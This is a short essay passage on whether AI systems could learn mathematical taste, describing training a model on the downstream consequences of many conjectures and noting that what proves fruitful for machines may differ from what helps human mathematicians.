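If taste is a learned ability to predict what will be fruitful, as Wick believes, there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't learn it. The main obstacle has been that feedback takes decades. Fast solvers might shorten the wait, because they can also explore what follows from a result. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the one about zeros above 7/8, so that result had already led to further mathematics by the day it appeared. A developer could let agents work for a month on the consequences of a thousand new conjectures, then train a model to predict which conjectures would lead furthest.

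Such a model would learn what is fruitful for AI systems using their existing methods, which may or may not be what mathematicians find fruitful. For example, a conjecture could lead machines to ten thousand further theorems without teaching people anything. A definition that made an old subject clear to students might also not help the machines prove anything new.
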